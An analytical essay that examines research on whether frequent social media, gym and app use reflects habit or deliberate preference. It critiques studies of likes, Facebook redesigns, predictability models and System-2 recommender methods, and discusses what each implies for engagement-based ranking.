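If both then follow the square-root rule from Lindström and colleagues' model, the 20% rise in Ines's expected likes shortens her wait by about 9%, or more than seven hours. Karl's usual twelve-hour wait shrinks by less than a minute, which no study could detect. He wants likes as much as she does and uses the same rule, but he has seen enough posts to know that one lucky photo barely changes how many likes he should expect on the next.

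The dissertation's comparison with each user's typical rewards does not remove this problem, because Ines and Karl had the same typical reward and the same surprise. Controlling for how much people care doesn't either. To rule it out, researchers would have to compare people with equal experience but different habits, which is hard because repeated posting builds both experience and habit.

Giving equal weight to the likes on every past post makes sense only if a person's audience stays about the same. When followers come and go, recent posts better predict how many likes the next one will get. Lindström and colleagues' model allows for this by using a fixed learning rate, which is the fraction of each surprise (likes received minus likes expected) that is added to the expectation. With a learning rate of 0.1, a surprise of 22 likes would raise the expectation by 2.2, whether the person had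 posted ten times or a thousand. Whether frequent posters are habitual or just experienced therefore depends partly on how they learn, which the regression doesn't measure.

### Measuring habit and learning separately

Turner, Gunschera and colleagues (2026), in *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media*, tried to measure both in the same person. They collected posts from 2,696 Twitter users, developed their analysis on 1,138 of them, registered it in advance and repeated it on the other 1,558. In the model that fitted the second group best, the expected wait is

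w × usual wait + (1 − w) × wait suited to expected likes

The usual wait is a running average of the person's recent waits, and the wait that expected likes would justify gets shorter as those likes rise. The habit weight w sets how much the usual wait counts relative to the other. If Karl's usual wait is 12 hours and his expected likes would justify a wait of 6, a habit weight of 0.8 gives 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 6 = 10.8 hours. A weight of 0.2 gives 7.2 hours.

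This mixture fitted better than habit or learning alone, and better than Lindström and colleagues' model. Frequent posters had higher habit weights, as Anderson and Wood's results would suggest, but the correlation was only about 0.11. It weakened but stayed significant when Turner and colleagues adjusted for the number of posts in each person's data. Frequent posters did not have detectably lower learning rates for likes. In a version of the model with separate learning rates for good and bad surprises, they learned less from bad ones.

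The learning rates are evidence against the idea that frequent posters are only experienced averagers. Karl's average hardly moves after a good or bad surprise, so his overall learning rate should have come out lower than Ines's. The weaker response to bad surprises also counts against the explanation that frequent posters have no room to speed up, since they can always slow down. This evidence is limited because none of the seven models the team compared allowed for a person whose learning slows with experience. The fitting procedure might have assigned a high habit weight to such a person because they posted steadily.

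The winning model also seems to leave out some of the response to likes. In the real data, a surprise of one standard deviation went with a change of −0.031 standard deviations in the next wait. In data simulated from the model, the change was only −0.011. Turner and colleagues conclude that the model underestimates learning from rewards. Its habit weight also measures only steadiness, so a shop assistant who posts the day's special every morning because customers ask for it would get a high weight.

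A response to likes isn't reliable evidence that a user's posting is goal-directed, either. The preprint of *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media* describes the process that follows likes as "goal-directed", while the published abstract calls it "reinforcement learning". In Keramati and colleagues' model, a stored value that rises after a reward belongs to the habit system. Ines may post sooner because she wants more likes, or because the most recent likes strengthened her tendency to post. To find out which, a researcher would have to make likes worthless to her and see whether she stopped posting.

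Responses to likes are also small and inconsistent. Mirea, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Reinforcement Effect of Social Media Likes in Depression*, analyzed more than 17 million posts from 7,736 Twitter users in three datasets. They estimated how the average likes on one day's posts related to the number of posts the next day, adjusting for how much the person had already been posting. The standardized effects were 0.030, 0.006 (not significant) and −0.017, so people in the third dataset tended to post slightly less after a day with more likes. People who usually received more likes responded more positively to them, which may explain the difference between datasets. This also suggests another reason for the Facebook result, since Anderson and Wood's habitual posters received fewer reactions per post than the others.

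With average effects this small, a company can't take one user's flat response to likes as a sign of habit. It also can't take a strong response as a sign of a considered wish. In all three of Mirea and colleagues' datasets, people with more depressive symptoms, or a diagnosis of depression, responded more strongly to likes. Mirea and colleagues suggest that some may be seeking reassurance or making up for a lack of social rewards offline. A system that gave extra weight to users who respond to likes would give extra weight to these people, whether or not they were happy with how they used the site.

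### A lasting change in likes

A randomized, lasting change in feedback would better separate habit from experience. A platform could recruit volunteers and, for three months, show the posts of a randomly chosen half to more of their followers. The extra likes would be real and would not depend on a good trip or a good photo. The platform could also tell some volunteers about the change in advance, so they would not have to discover it from their own posts.

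| Poster | One post with many likes | Lasting rise, not announced | Lasting rise, announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants likes, 10 earlier posts | Posts sooner | Posts sooner | Posts sooner |
| Wants likes, averages 1,000 earlier posts | Almost no change | Posts sooner, but only gradually | Posts sooner at once |
| Posts out of habit | Little change | Little change | Little change |

The length of the trial matters. If every one of Karl's photos began to get 32 likes, a week of posting twice a day would raise his average from 10 to only 10.3. He would need 100 posts, or fifty days, to reach

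(1,000 × 10 + 100 × 32) / 1,100 = 12

which is where a single photo took Ines. A study that lasts one or two weeks, like the two on Facebook and Twitter, could therefore mistake him for a habitual poster. The announcement gets around this, much as the message about the treasure did in the money experiment, because someone who believes it can change their plans immediately.

More likes usually bring more alerts, and an alert is a cue. A habitual poster who gets twice as many alerts may open the app more often and post more, which would look like a goal-directed response. So the platform should send both groups the same number of alerts at the same times. It should also run a version in which posts by some consenting volunteers reach fewer followers, because even someone who posts seven times a day can easily post less. Anderson and Wood also studied a redesign of Facebook, but it changed cues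 and rewards together, so it can't replace such a trial.

The platform would still have to check that each volunteer had noticed the change and cared about it. If Karl posts at breakfast and lunch throughout the three months, he may be posting out of habit or for his sister. The trial could show that likes do not drive his posting, but it could not show that he would be content to stop.

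## Changed cues and predictable routines

Because habits depend on cues, researchers can also test for them by changing the cue and keeping the reward the same. Suppose an update moves the transit app from the first screen to the second on both Karl's and Ines's phones. The departure times are still one swipe away. Ines swipes because she wants to know about her train. Karl picks up his phone at eight, finds a weather icon in the app's usual place and puts the phone down without looking further, which suggests that he had been opening the app out of habit.

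In a 2011 study by Neal and colleagues, described in *Context-sensitivity of behavior in field data* (Buyalskaya, Ho and colleagues, 2023), participants got either fresh or stale popcorn. In a cinema, people with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the movies kept eating even when it was stale. They ate less when it was stale if they were in a meeting room or had to eat with their non-dominant hand. Switching hands doesn't change the taste, so it must have interrupted a practiced response. People with weaker habits ate less when the popcorn was stale, even in the cinema.

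### Two redesigns of Facebook

Anderson and Wood looked for a similar interruption in old Facebook records. In their 2020 review, they examined a change that they date to July 20, 2008, which made it easier to see posts on friends' "walls", the message boards on users' profiles. In the second study of their 2023 paper, they examined a change that they date to April 20, 2007, which moved more of friends' posts to the top of the news feed and added a prompt with the user's name, the word "is" and a blank to fill in. The 2023 paper calls the 2008 change "earlier", but it came fifteen months after the 2007 change.

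For each redesign, the researchers compared the time between a user's wall posts in the month before and the month after. They used the number of posts in roughly the previous six months as a stand-in for habit. Both sets of records come from data that Vishwanath and colleagues published in 2009, so many of the same people may appear in both.

| | April 2007 change | July 2008 change |
|---|---|---|
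| Users | 5,319 | 9,469 |
| Wall posts | 41,199 | 53,208 |
| Who posted sooner afterwards | Users with fewer than about 60 earlier posts | Users with fewer than about 95 earlier posts |
| Who posted later afterwards | Users with more | Users with more |

The 2007 result comes from a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

change in log gap = −0.181 + 0.003 × earlier posts

For someone who had posted weekly, or 26 times in six months, the gap between posts became about 10% shorter (a change of −0.10). For someone who had posted daily, or 180 times, the gap became about 43% longer (a change of 0.36). Anderson and Wood conclude that the redesign encouraged occasional posters but disrupted the cues that frequent posters relied on.

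The estimate for daily posters is less reliable than it looks. The average user in the 2007 study had posted 14.7 times in six months, with a standard deviation of 19.8, so a daily poster was more than eight standard deviations above the average. Few users can have been that active, so their estimate depends heavily on the line's slope among people who posted much less.

The 2008 study has the same problem in a more extreme form. Anderson and Wood calculate that a user with 500 earlier posts waited about 6.5 seconds longer between posts after the change. But with their published coefficients, the model puts this user's typical gap before the change at

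e^(12.91 − 0.02 × 500) ≈ 18 seconds

Someone who posts 500 times in about half a year posts every eight or nine hours on average. Posting in bursts would make the typical gap shorter, but hardly as short as 18 seconds. The line evidently fits badly for the heaviest users, who are the people the study is about.

The overall effect in the 2007 study was also very small (f² = 0.0003, compared with 0.005 in the Instagram study of likes).

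### Other reasons to slow down

A frequent poster might post less often after a redesign because the site has become harder to use. In an online experiment by Garaialde and colleagues, cited by Anderson and Wood, people practiced extensively with one format for alerts and menus, then became slower and less accurate when it changed. As with Ines and the moved departures button, such slips don't show that anyone has stopped wanting the result. A few lost seconds wouldn't lengthen the gap between posts by much, but a frustrated user may give up and come back later.

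Frequent posters returned to their old rate in the months after the 2007 redesign. Anderson and Wood take this as a sign that posting had become automatic again on the new page. But people who posted deliberately would also have returned to their old rate once they had learned the new layout.

Research on voting has a similar problem. Buyalskaya and colleagues mention a study in which turnout fell after Los Angeles County merged voting precincts. The familiar polling place may have been a cue to vote, but some voters also had to travel farther, which could explain the drop.

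Frequent posters may simply have disliked the redesign. Anderson and Wood asked 243 current Facebook users how such a change would affect their posting. Those who posted more often, or more automatically, were more likely to predict that they would speed up. However, by the time of the survey, long after 2007, prompts and busy feeds were familiar to everyone. Someone who used friends' walls for semi-private conversation in 2008 might well have written less once those posts became easier for others to see, which would be a goal-directed response to a larger audience.

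Regression to the mean could also slow heavy posters down. Suppose Karl posts twice a day all winter because storms keep closing stations, then gradually returns to his usual twice a week. He would be classified as a heavy poster based on his winter posts, and the gaps between his posts would lengthen through the spring whether or not Facebook changed anything. To check for this, Anderson and Wood repeated the 2007 analysis using May 20 as an imaginary redesign date, then using the days on either side. They found no significant difference between heavy and light posters.

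This check helps, but the three dates use almost the same posts, so they amount to one check. The check also comes a month after the real redesign, when much of the drift back to normal might already have happened. A better check would use a date without a redesign and count earlier posts up to one month before it, as the real analysis did. A comparison group that kept the old page would have been better still, since it would also have accounted for exams and the end of the school year.

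Even without its other flaws, this study would have had trouble isolating the effect of changed cues. The 2007 redesign showed users more of their friends' posts and invited them to write about themselves, so it changed the rewards of visiting as well as the layout. Anderson and Wood acknowledge that they couldn't identify which cues had changed for each user.

### Predicting gym visits and hand-washing

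Researchers can also measure how closely a person's behavior follows cues without changing them. If a habit ties an action to a context, the context should predict the action better as the habit grows stronger. Psychologists have traditionally estimated habit strength with questionnaires that combine how often people do something with how stable the setting is. *What can machine learning teach us about habit formation?* (2023) instead uses two very large datasets and a method called Predicting Context Sensitivity.

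One dataset contains more than 12 million visits to a North American gym chain. The other contains more than 40 million occasions on which hospital workers entered or left a patient's room and a badge system recorded whether they washed their hands. Buyalskaya (2021), a doctoral thesis with an earlier version of the study, analyzes 30,110 gymgoers, half of whom had records covering more than four years, and 3,124 hospital workers with about 100 shifts each.

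The method treats each person separately. For every day in Ines's gym record, it lists features of the context, including the day of the week, the month, the number of days since her last visit, her visits in the past week and how many weeks in a row she has come on that weekday. It then fits

chance of a visit = 1 / (1 + e^(−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)))

where each x is a feature of the context and each b is how strongly that feature predicts a visit. The fitting procedure, called LASSO, adds a penalty for large coefficients. This pushes many of them to zero and leaves a shorter list of predictors for each person.

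The team holds back about 15% of Ines's days and uses them to test the model. Her score is the chance that the model gives a higher probability of a visit to a randomly chosen day when she went than to a randomly chosen day when she didn't. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. In the thesis, the average gymgoer scored 0.77.

People who go to the gym about equally often can have very different scores. Buyalskaya compares two people who went nine and ten times in March 2018. The one who kept to a weekly pattern scored above 0.94, while the other, who did not, scored 0.55.

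The most important predictor of a gym visit was the time since the last one. For 76% of gymgoers, a longer absence made a visit less likely. On Mondays, 57% were more likely to visit and 11% were less likely. The split was more even on Saturdays. Among hospital workers, the best predictor of hand-washing was how often they had washed on the previous shift, and most were more likely to wash when leaving a room than when entering it.

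These lists are only a rough guide to a person's cues. When two features are correlated, LASSO may keep one and drop the other almost arbitrarily. Buyalskaya and colleagues warn that the coefficients have no standard errors, so nobody can say with statistical confidence that Mondays matter more to one person than to another.

### How predictability grows

To follow habit formation over time, the thesis fits the model to a person's first two weeks, then to the first four, the first six and so on. It treats each score as an average over the whole period and works out how predictable the person was at the end of it. If Ines scores 0.60 over four weeks and 0.64 over six, the last two weeks come to

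(6 × 0.64 − 4 × 0.60) / 2 = 0.72

Buyalskaya then fits a curve that rises and levels off, and counts a habit as formed when the curve reaches 95% of its final height. In the thesis, the median time to form a gym habit was 211 days, and the middle half of people took between 85 and 597 days. Caltech's *No Magic Number for Time It Takes to Form Habits* reports the published averages as about six months for the gym and a few weeks for hand-washing.

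The curve fitted well for only 45% of gymgoers, so the 211-day figure applies only to them. The rising scores are also ambiguous, because a model can learn more about a person from a year of records than from two weeks. Someone who has kept the same routine for a decade might therefore seem to be forming a habit. The team could check this by running the method on simulated gymgoers whose routines never change.

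The hand-washing records have other problems. They begin when the hospitals introduced the badges, which the team treats as a "shock" after which workers had to rebuild their habits. Caltech quotes Buyalskaya acknowledging that some workers may already have had the habit. Workers also knew the badges were recording them, so some may have washed to avoid trouble with a manager. Buyalskaya and colleagues left out workers who washed on more than 80% of occasions, because LASSO works poorly when one answer dominates. Those workers are arguably the most likely to have a strong habit.

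### Predictable people and incentives

If predictability reflects habit, predictable people should respond less when the reward changes. *What can machine learning teach us about habit formation?* reports that more predictable gymgoers responded less to StepUp, a program that offered incentives to visit the gym.

This fits the idea of habit, but StepUp added a reward, while a devaluation experiment makes an existing one less valuable. A predictable schedule can also keep someone from responding to a new reward. If Ines is free only on Mondays and already goes every Monday, she can't respond to an offer of money for extra visits, however much she wants it.

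In another test in the thesis, Buyalskaya compared how 7,355 gymgoers responded to unusually good or bad weather before and after the estimated date they formed a habit. Such weather presumably changes how attractive the gym is, so it should affect people less once they have a habit, but Buyalskaya found no difference. This is weak evidence against habit, because the weather may matter little to people who exercise indoors and the estimated dates are uncertain. Still, the test avoids comparing busy people with free ones, and its result doesn't support the idea that rising predictability made people less sensitive to rewards.

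### A class every Monday

Suppose Ines takes a dance class on Mondays because she likes the teacher, and misses one class in five. The model soon learns to predict a visit every Monday and none on other days. In five weeks she makes 4 visits, skips 1 Monday and stays home on 30 other days. The model rates each visit above all 30 of the other days and ties it with the skipped Monday, so her score is

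(30 + ½) / 31 ≈ 0.98

A member who comes to a weekly class because of its teacher is almost perfectly predictable, but her behavior is entirely goal-directed. If the teacher moved the class to Wednesday, she would come on Wednesday, and if the teacher left, she might cancel her membership.

Karl could have the opposite pattern. He turns into the gym's parking lot whenever he drives home past it, but his route depends on where his employer sends him that day. The records don't include his route, so his visits look random and his score is low, even though a single cue triggers nearly all of them.

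Buyalskaya describes highly predictable behaviors as candidates for habits, and notes that the records contain no measure of automaticity. Questionnaire studies do link automaticity to stable contexts. *Habits, Quick and Easy*, for example, found that people who exercised, washed their hands, smoked or took medication in a more stable context also reported doing so more automatically. For hand-washing, the link was weaker among people who considered it simple. If the same applies to opening an app, which is also very simple, a stable context may be a poor indicator of how automatic the action is.

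The type of habit may matter too. *Context Stability in Habit Building Increases Automaticity and Goal Attainment* followed mostly young people who had planned to perform a useful habit once a day. It cautions that phone checking, which can happen every few minutes, may relate differently to place and time, and that very strong habits may carry over easily to new settings.

### Taste or the effect of the past

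People's own earlier behavior was the best predictor in both sets of records. This raises a problem that the economist James Heckman analyzed around 1980 using employment records. People who were out of work last year are more likely to be out of work this year. Unemployment may have hurt their chances of finding work, or their chances may have been poor all along. Economists call the first explanation state dependence, meaning that past choices or events affect present ones. The second is a stable difference between people, which in consumer research usually means a difference in taste.

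Two hypothetical apps show how hard it is to separate habit from differences in taste. Half the users of the first app love it and open it on 90% of days, while the other half open it on 10%. Nobody's choice depends on the day before. Users of the second app all have the same taste, but each has an 82% chance of opening it if they opened it yesterday and an 18% chance if they didn't. Pooled across users, the first app has the same 82% and 18% rates.

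| | First app: different tastes | Second app: state dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Opened yesterday | 82% open today | 82% open today |
| Did not open yesterday | 18% open today | 18% open today |
| Opened two days ago but not yesterday | 50% open today | 18% open today |

Two days of data can't distinguish an app people open out of habit from one that some people like more than others. A third day can if tastes are stable, because missing a day doesn't make an enthusiast less likely to return. But tastes also change, as when someone planning a trip opens a transit app every day for three weeks and then stops. Yesterday's visit then predicts today's, even though the person makes a new decision each morning.

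Researchers can separate habit from differences in taste by randomly giving some people incentives to change their behavior, then checking whether the groups still differ after the incentives end. In *Naiveté, Projection Bias, and Habit Formation in Gym Attendance*, Acland and Levy (2014) paid people to go to the gym and found that attendance was still higher after the payments ended. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) gave people temporary incentives to use social media less, and the reduction also persisted. Because the incentives were assigned at random, different tastes can't explain why the groups still differed afterwards.

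Quirks in a platform's recommendations are another source of random variation, because they can put different titles in front of similar viewers. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025) fitted a model to Netflix viewing records in which a title's appeal depends on the viewer's taste, past viewing and whether Netflix recommends it. They used the quirks to help separate these influences. This is a better basis for a training signal than treating every view as a sign of taste, because it accounts for recommendations and past viewing.

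Even a perfect estimate of state dependence would not measure habit in the psychologists' sense, because past use can lead to more use for other reasons. Someone who watched the first four episodes of a series last night is more likely to watch the fifth tonight, usually because they want to know what happens. Past use can also give people skill, a feed tuned to their interests or friends on the site, all of which are good reasons to return.

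Buyalskaya and colleagues describe the economic theory of "rational addiction", in which consuming something today makes it more valuable tomorrow and people take this into account. A smoker who hears about a future tax increase may quit before it takes effect. Economists call this smoking a habit, but psychologists would call it goal-directed because it depends on beliefs and desires about the future. Simulations show that the standard test for such planning can give a false positive when consumption changes slowly, even if past consumption has no effect on people's choices.

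### Moving a cue at random

A platform could improve on the Facebook studies by moving one cue for a random half of its users. It would also need to know which users want the activity, since moving the cue should most affect people who visit out of habit and don't especially want what they find.

The position of a button inside the app may be a better cue to change than alerts, times or places. Anderson and Wood cite research in which alerts increased visits most among habitual users, but an alert also tells people that there is something new to see, so removing it takes away information as well as a cue. A button's position doesn't give people that information. Anderson and Wood also note evidence that time and place have little effect on habitual app use.

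Suppose a photo-sharing app has a tab for short videos in the middle of its menu bar. A month before a trial, the company asks 12,000 volunteers about various features, including whether they want to spend time on short videos. In the trial, it leaves the tab in place for a third of them and moves it to an empty spot at the end of the bar for another third. The volunteers whose tab moved get a notice showing the new position and tap the tab once for practice, so they all know where to find it.

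People still have to search briefly for the moved tab, and those who barely want the videos may not bother. Their visits would then fall most even if they had no habit. For the last third, the company therefore leaves the tab in place but adds a loading delay equal to the time people in a pilot test took to find the moved tab. The numbers below are invented.

| Visits to the tab per week | Unchanged | Slower to load | Moved |
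|---|---|---|---|
| Users who want short videos | 20 | 18 | 17 |
| Users who would rather not watch them | 20 | 15 | 9 |

When the tab is moved, the first group, who want the videos, makes 3 fewer visits a week, and the second group makes 11 fewer. The second group also makes 5 fewer visits when the tab is slow but not moved, so the moved cue accounts for about 6 of the 11. In the first group, it accounts for only 1 of the 3. The difference between 6 and 1 is the best evidence that cues bring in people who would rather not be there. A company that compared only the moved and unchanged tabs would have attributed too much of the drop to habit.

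The company should also follow the volunteers for several weeks. Those who want the videos should soon visit as often as before. If the others' visits also recover, they may have formed a new habit around the new position, or they may have wanted the videos more than they admitted. Taps on the empty space where the tab used to be would help show how long the old response lasts, though some volunteers may tap there only because they forgot that the tab had moved.

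Users may still have a habit even if visits don't fall, because opening the app, feeling bored or finishing a conversation could each trigger a visit to the tab wherever it is. The company would have to repeat the trial with other cues before concluding that the visits were deliberate.

Users don't always welcome a fall in their visits. People rely on cues to remind them of things they want to do, and someone who enjoys a friend's weekly video may miss it when the tab is out of sight. The company should therefore ask volunteers at the end whether they missed anything, and give less weight to the old visits only for those who are glad they visited less.

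## Inferring deliberate preferences from sessions and return visits

A trial that moves a tab or pauses new photos takes weeks and loses the company some visits. Some researchers instead try to infer users' wishes from logs the company already has. They model each user as two decision-makers, an impulsive System 1 and a deliberate System 2, and try to infer System 2's preferences from the length of sessions or the timing of return visits. The calculations can be exact, but they rest on assumptions that the logs can't confirm, and habit doesn't fully match either system.

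### Two decision-makers in one session

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) mathematically model the problem that the smart pantry illustrates. A user goes through a feed one item at a time. Each item has an impulsive appeal u to System 1 and a considered value v to System 2, and the user could spend the same time on something else worth W. If u is positive, System 1 continues to the next item. If u is zero or negative, System 2 decides whether to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues treat System 2's preferences as the user's real ones.

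Suppose Karl is watching short videos of trains, and each has a probability p of appealing to System 1. The average number of videos until one fails to appeal and System 2 regains control is

1 / (1 − p)

If p is 0.90, Karl's runs average 10 videos. If the platform finds catchier videos and p rises to 0.95, they average 20, even though v is unchanged and each video is worth no more to him than before.

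System 2 has a limited appetite too. After each item it still wants more with probability q, so left to itself it would watch 1/(1 − q) items on average. Once it has had enough, Karl gets nothing more from the videos, but he stays until System 1 lets go. This adds p/(1 − p) items on average, one fewer than the full run, because the last video he wanted may be the one that fails to appeal. If the average value of an item is V, then

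average session = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value to the user = (V − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

The table uses invented values, with V = 3 and W = 1.

| Feed | p | q | Average session | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0.90 | 19 items | 11 |
| Catchier items | 0.95 | 0.90 | 29 items | 1 |
| Items that interest System 2 for longer | 0.90 | 0.95 | 29 items | 31 |

Both changes lengthen the average session by ten items, so a platform that measured only session length would consider them equally successful, even though one nearly triples what Karl gets out of the feed and the other leaves him with almost nothing. More detailed data on length wouldn't help, because swapping p and q in this model doesn't change the distribution of session lengths.

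System 2 also decides whether to open the app, and opens it only if it expects a positive net value. If the platform raises p again, from 0.95 to 0.96, the unwanted part of the session grows from 19 items to 24 and the net value falls to −4, so Karl stops coming. The platform's records would show his sessions getting steadily longer until he quit.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximizing engagement comes close to maximizing users' net value if no item is very "moreish" (their word for content that makes people want just one more) and all items are about equally valuable. But engagement can mislead even when users aren't impulsive. A long series of instructional videos may keep a fully deliberate user watching for an hour when one short video would have answered the question.

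Moreishness differs from habit. In this model, System 1 responds to the appeal of the item on the screen, and repetition doesn't strengthen that response. Someone who scrolls out of habit may keep going through videos that don't appeal to them. Kleinberg and colleagues treat users as static and name habit formation as a subject for later work.

### Observations beyond session length

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several ways a platform could tell which kind of feed it has, including observing how satisfaction changes with session length. In the feed with catchier items, surveys after each session should show that satisfaction rises up to about 19 items and then falls, and a 60-item session would leave the user about 10 points worse off. In the feed that interests System 2 for longer, satisfaction would keep rising, and a 60-item session would be worth about 73 points.

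A platform could also ask people how many videos they want to watch and compare the answer with how many they do watch. If Karl wants 10 videos and watches 29, the 19 extra videos imply that p is 0.95. The platform shouldn't simply try to shrink this gap, because the gap is zero for anyone who stays away.

Some of the evidence doesn't require a survey. If sessions get longer while fewer people visit, the content is probably becoming more moreish and less worthwhile. An enforced break gives System 2 a chance to act, so if users often leave a feed right after one, System 1 was probably keeping them there. Autoplay removes breaks, so if switching it on increases viewing of celebrity gossip far more than of science lessons, the gossip is probably more moreish.

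Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that these inferences depend on the designer being right about how a break or autoplay affects the user. A user might swipe the break away out of habit, and the platform would conclude that staying was a System 2 choice. Someone who was enjoying the feed might also leave at a break because they remember a phone call they have to make.

The number of options on a page also affects which system chooses. Suppose each thumbnail has a 20% chance of appealing to System 1. The chance that at least one appeals to it is 36% with two thumbnails and 89% with ten. A longer page gives System 2 a better selection but fewer opportunities to choose from it. If a test of longer pages finds more viewing, either effect could be responsible.

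### Splitting the return rate

If people opened an app only by deliberate (System 2) choice, return visits would be better evidence of value than anything that happens during a session. *System-2 Recommenders* (Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, 2024) develops this idea but also allows for impulsive returns. It models how each session affects the rate of later visits, rather than what people do within a session, and assumes that the effect of impulsive appeal fades quickly while the effect of usefulness lasts.

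The model is a Hawkes process, a type of point process in which each event temporarily raises the chance of further events. Seismologists use such processes for earthquakes and aftershocks. At any moment, a user's expected rate of visits is

μ + Σ (a₁β₁e^(−β₁d) + a₂β₂e^(−β₂d))

Here μ is a constant base rate, the sum runs over all the user's earlier sessions, and d is the time since each one. Each session directly triggers a₁ extra visits through System 1 and a₂ through System 2. The two effects decay at rates β₁ and β₂, and the model requires β₁ > β₂.

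This example uses the decay rates from the team's main simulations, 4 and 1, and measures time in days. A catchy session has a₁ = 0.4 and a₂ = 0.1, and a useful session has a₁ = 0.1 and a₂ = 0.4.

| Time since the session | Extra visits per day after a catchy session | Extra visits per day after a useful session |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.70 | 0.80 |
| 1 day | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 2 days | 0.01 | 0.05 |

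Each session triggers half an extra visit in total, so a company that counted only return visits would value the sessions equally. The model distinguishes them by when the user comes back.

To use the model, a platform describes each item by known features, such as its topic and style, and averages those features over the items in a session. Each user has two unknown sets of preferences over the features, one that determines a₁ and one that determines a₂. The algorithm finds the preferences, base rate and decay rates that make the user's actual visit times most likely. It then ranks new items by the System 2 preferences alone.

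Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, only one set of values fits the data, and that the estimates approach it as the data grow. The proof relies on the fact that a sum of two exponential decays with different rates can be split into those two decays in only one way. The conditions are as follows:

- The two decay rates differ.
- The platform knows the items' features and the formula that connects them to a₁ and a₂.
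- The user's sessions vary enough to cover every feature, and for at least one stretch of time the user would have seen the same items whenever they arrived.
- What the user sees in a session doesn't depend on when they visited before.

Many real feeds would break the last condition, which the team calls crucial. A feed that changes its selection after a week's absence, or retrains on yesterday's visits, shows content that depends on the user's earlier arrivals.

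The team tested the method only on synthetic data, generated from the same model for one simulated user with 1,000 items and 10 features. The estimates improved with more data and with a wider gap between the decay rates. When the rates were equal, the errors in both sets of preferences were very large. Ranking by the estimated System 2 preferences achieved the highest utility possible in the simulation. When the two sets of preferences conflicted even slightly, ranking by their sum, which stood in for engagement, achieved only about half that utility.

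These results show that the method can work if people behave as the model assumes, but it may need a lot of data. The tests of the decay rates used 1,024 samples of 1,000 sessions each, which would take someone who opened an app ten times a day about 280 years to produce. Agarwal and colleagues suggest pooling the records of similar users, which would help if those users did have similar preferences.

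### When a habit passes for utility

The proof shows that a platform can separate the part of the return rate that fades quickly from the part that fades slowly, but it assumes that the slow part reflects utility. But opening an app is one of the parts of a session most likely to be habitual, and habits can last much longer than a day or two.

Some habitual visits would do little harm. If Karl opens the transit app at eight no matter what he saw on it the day before, his visits are unrelated to the content, so the model should assign most of them to the base rate μ, which doesn't affect the ranking. Agarwal and colleagues say they don't model long-term addictive behavior in which a person's presence may be unrelated to their experience on the platform.

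Content that builds a habit is a bigger problem. Prompt rewards in a stable setting strengthen habits, and a catchy video rewards the viewer within seconds. Suppose Karl watches such videos every evening on the sofa and forms a habit that brings him back for weeks. The extra visits fade slowly, so the algorithm attributes them to utility. Ines watches a video about bicycle brakes, fixes hers and has no reason to return. The algorithm might separate the two effects perfectly but mislabel them, and so recommend Karl's evening videos as more useful.

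In the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, temporary incentives had a lasting effect, so it is risky to assume that a slow-fading effect on visits comes from usefulness. The experiment doesn't show which videos or posts build habits.

Agarwal and colleagues defend the use of return visits by citing evidence that utility and long-term retention are correlated, and they expect their method to beat engagement on average even if the model is only roughly right. This is plausible, since people abandon products that are no use to them, but the connection can be weak. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) scored the sentiment of developers' prompts to an AI tool and found a correlation of only 0.15 with whether they came back later, which accounts for about 2% of the variation. The users who left had a wider and more negative range of scores than those who returned, who were mostly neutral. Prompt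 sentiment is a rough measure of satisfaction, but these results suggest that leaving is better evidence of a bad experience than returning is of a good one.

### What Pinterest measured

The same doubt applies to Meta's use of hearts as a sign that chatbot users will come back, and to deployed systems that treat return visits as a reward. Pinterest, where people collect pictures and links called Pins, has published two detailed accounts of such systems.

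In *Save, Revisit, Retain*, Jiang, Ordorica and colleagues (2025) studied people who return to Pins they have saved. In one of their examples, a user saves a ramen recipe, scrolls past it on their own board several days later, then taps it to read the details. The tap is better evidence of a goal than opening the app, because the user chose a particular Pin. Scrolling past the recipe is weaker evidence than the tap, because the user could have been looking for something else.

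The data fit this distinction. Taps on saved Pins correlated more strongly with activity over the following month than scrolling past them did. People who returned to a saved Pin sooner were also active on more days, but Jiang and colleagues caution that active people may come back sooner anyway, and that notifications and changes in what users want can also influence returns.

The team then trained Pinterest's ranker to predict whether a user would save a Pin and revisit it. A revisit meant tapping the Pin within a week or scrolling past it on the day it was saved. Taps within a week amounted to 9% of the number of saves and same-day scroll-pasts to 25.8%, so most positive labels probably came from scroll-pasts, which are weaker evidence.

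In a two-month Pinterest test in 2025 with about 12 million users in each group, the new ranker increased taps on saved Pins within a week by 1.18%, total time spent by 0.39% and active users by 0.10%. Because the test was a controlled experiment, the new ranker very likely caused these increases. The experiment can't show whether the additional visits were worth making.

Results for individual topics suggest that such a ranker might undervalue Pins that people use without reopening. People saved many Pins about health, parenting and crafts but revisited them relatively seldom. Jiang and colleagues describe these topics as needing more practice in real life. Someone who learns a back stretch from a Pin, for example, may do it every morning without opening the Pin again. With the new ranker, saves tended to fall for topics with the lowest predicted rates of saving and revisiting, including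 health and finance.

In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) looked for behavior that predicts whether occasional users will become regular ones. They selected people who had been active on at most one day in each of the two weeks before a given day. About 4% of them were active on at least three days in each of the two weeks after it. The team asked which actions on that day distinguished this 4% from the rest.

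When the team compared each person's activity with their past activity, almost every signal was positive, including clicks on Pins and light contact with many topics. Several of these signals became negative when the team instead divided the activity by the number of Pins the person had seen.

| Signal | Compared with the user's own history | Adjusted for the number of Pins seen |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks on Pins | Positive | Negative |
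| Light contact with many topics | Positive | Negative |
| Use of several parts of the site | Positive | Negative |
| Saves | Positive | Positive |
| Exploring from one Pin to related ones | Positive | Positive |
| Deep engagement with varied topics | Positive | Positive |

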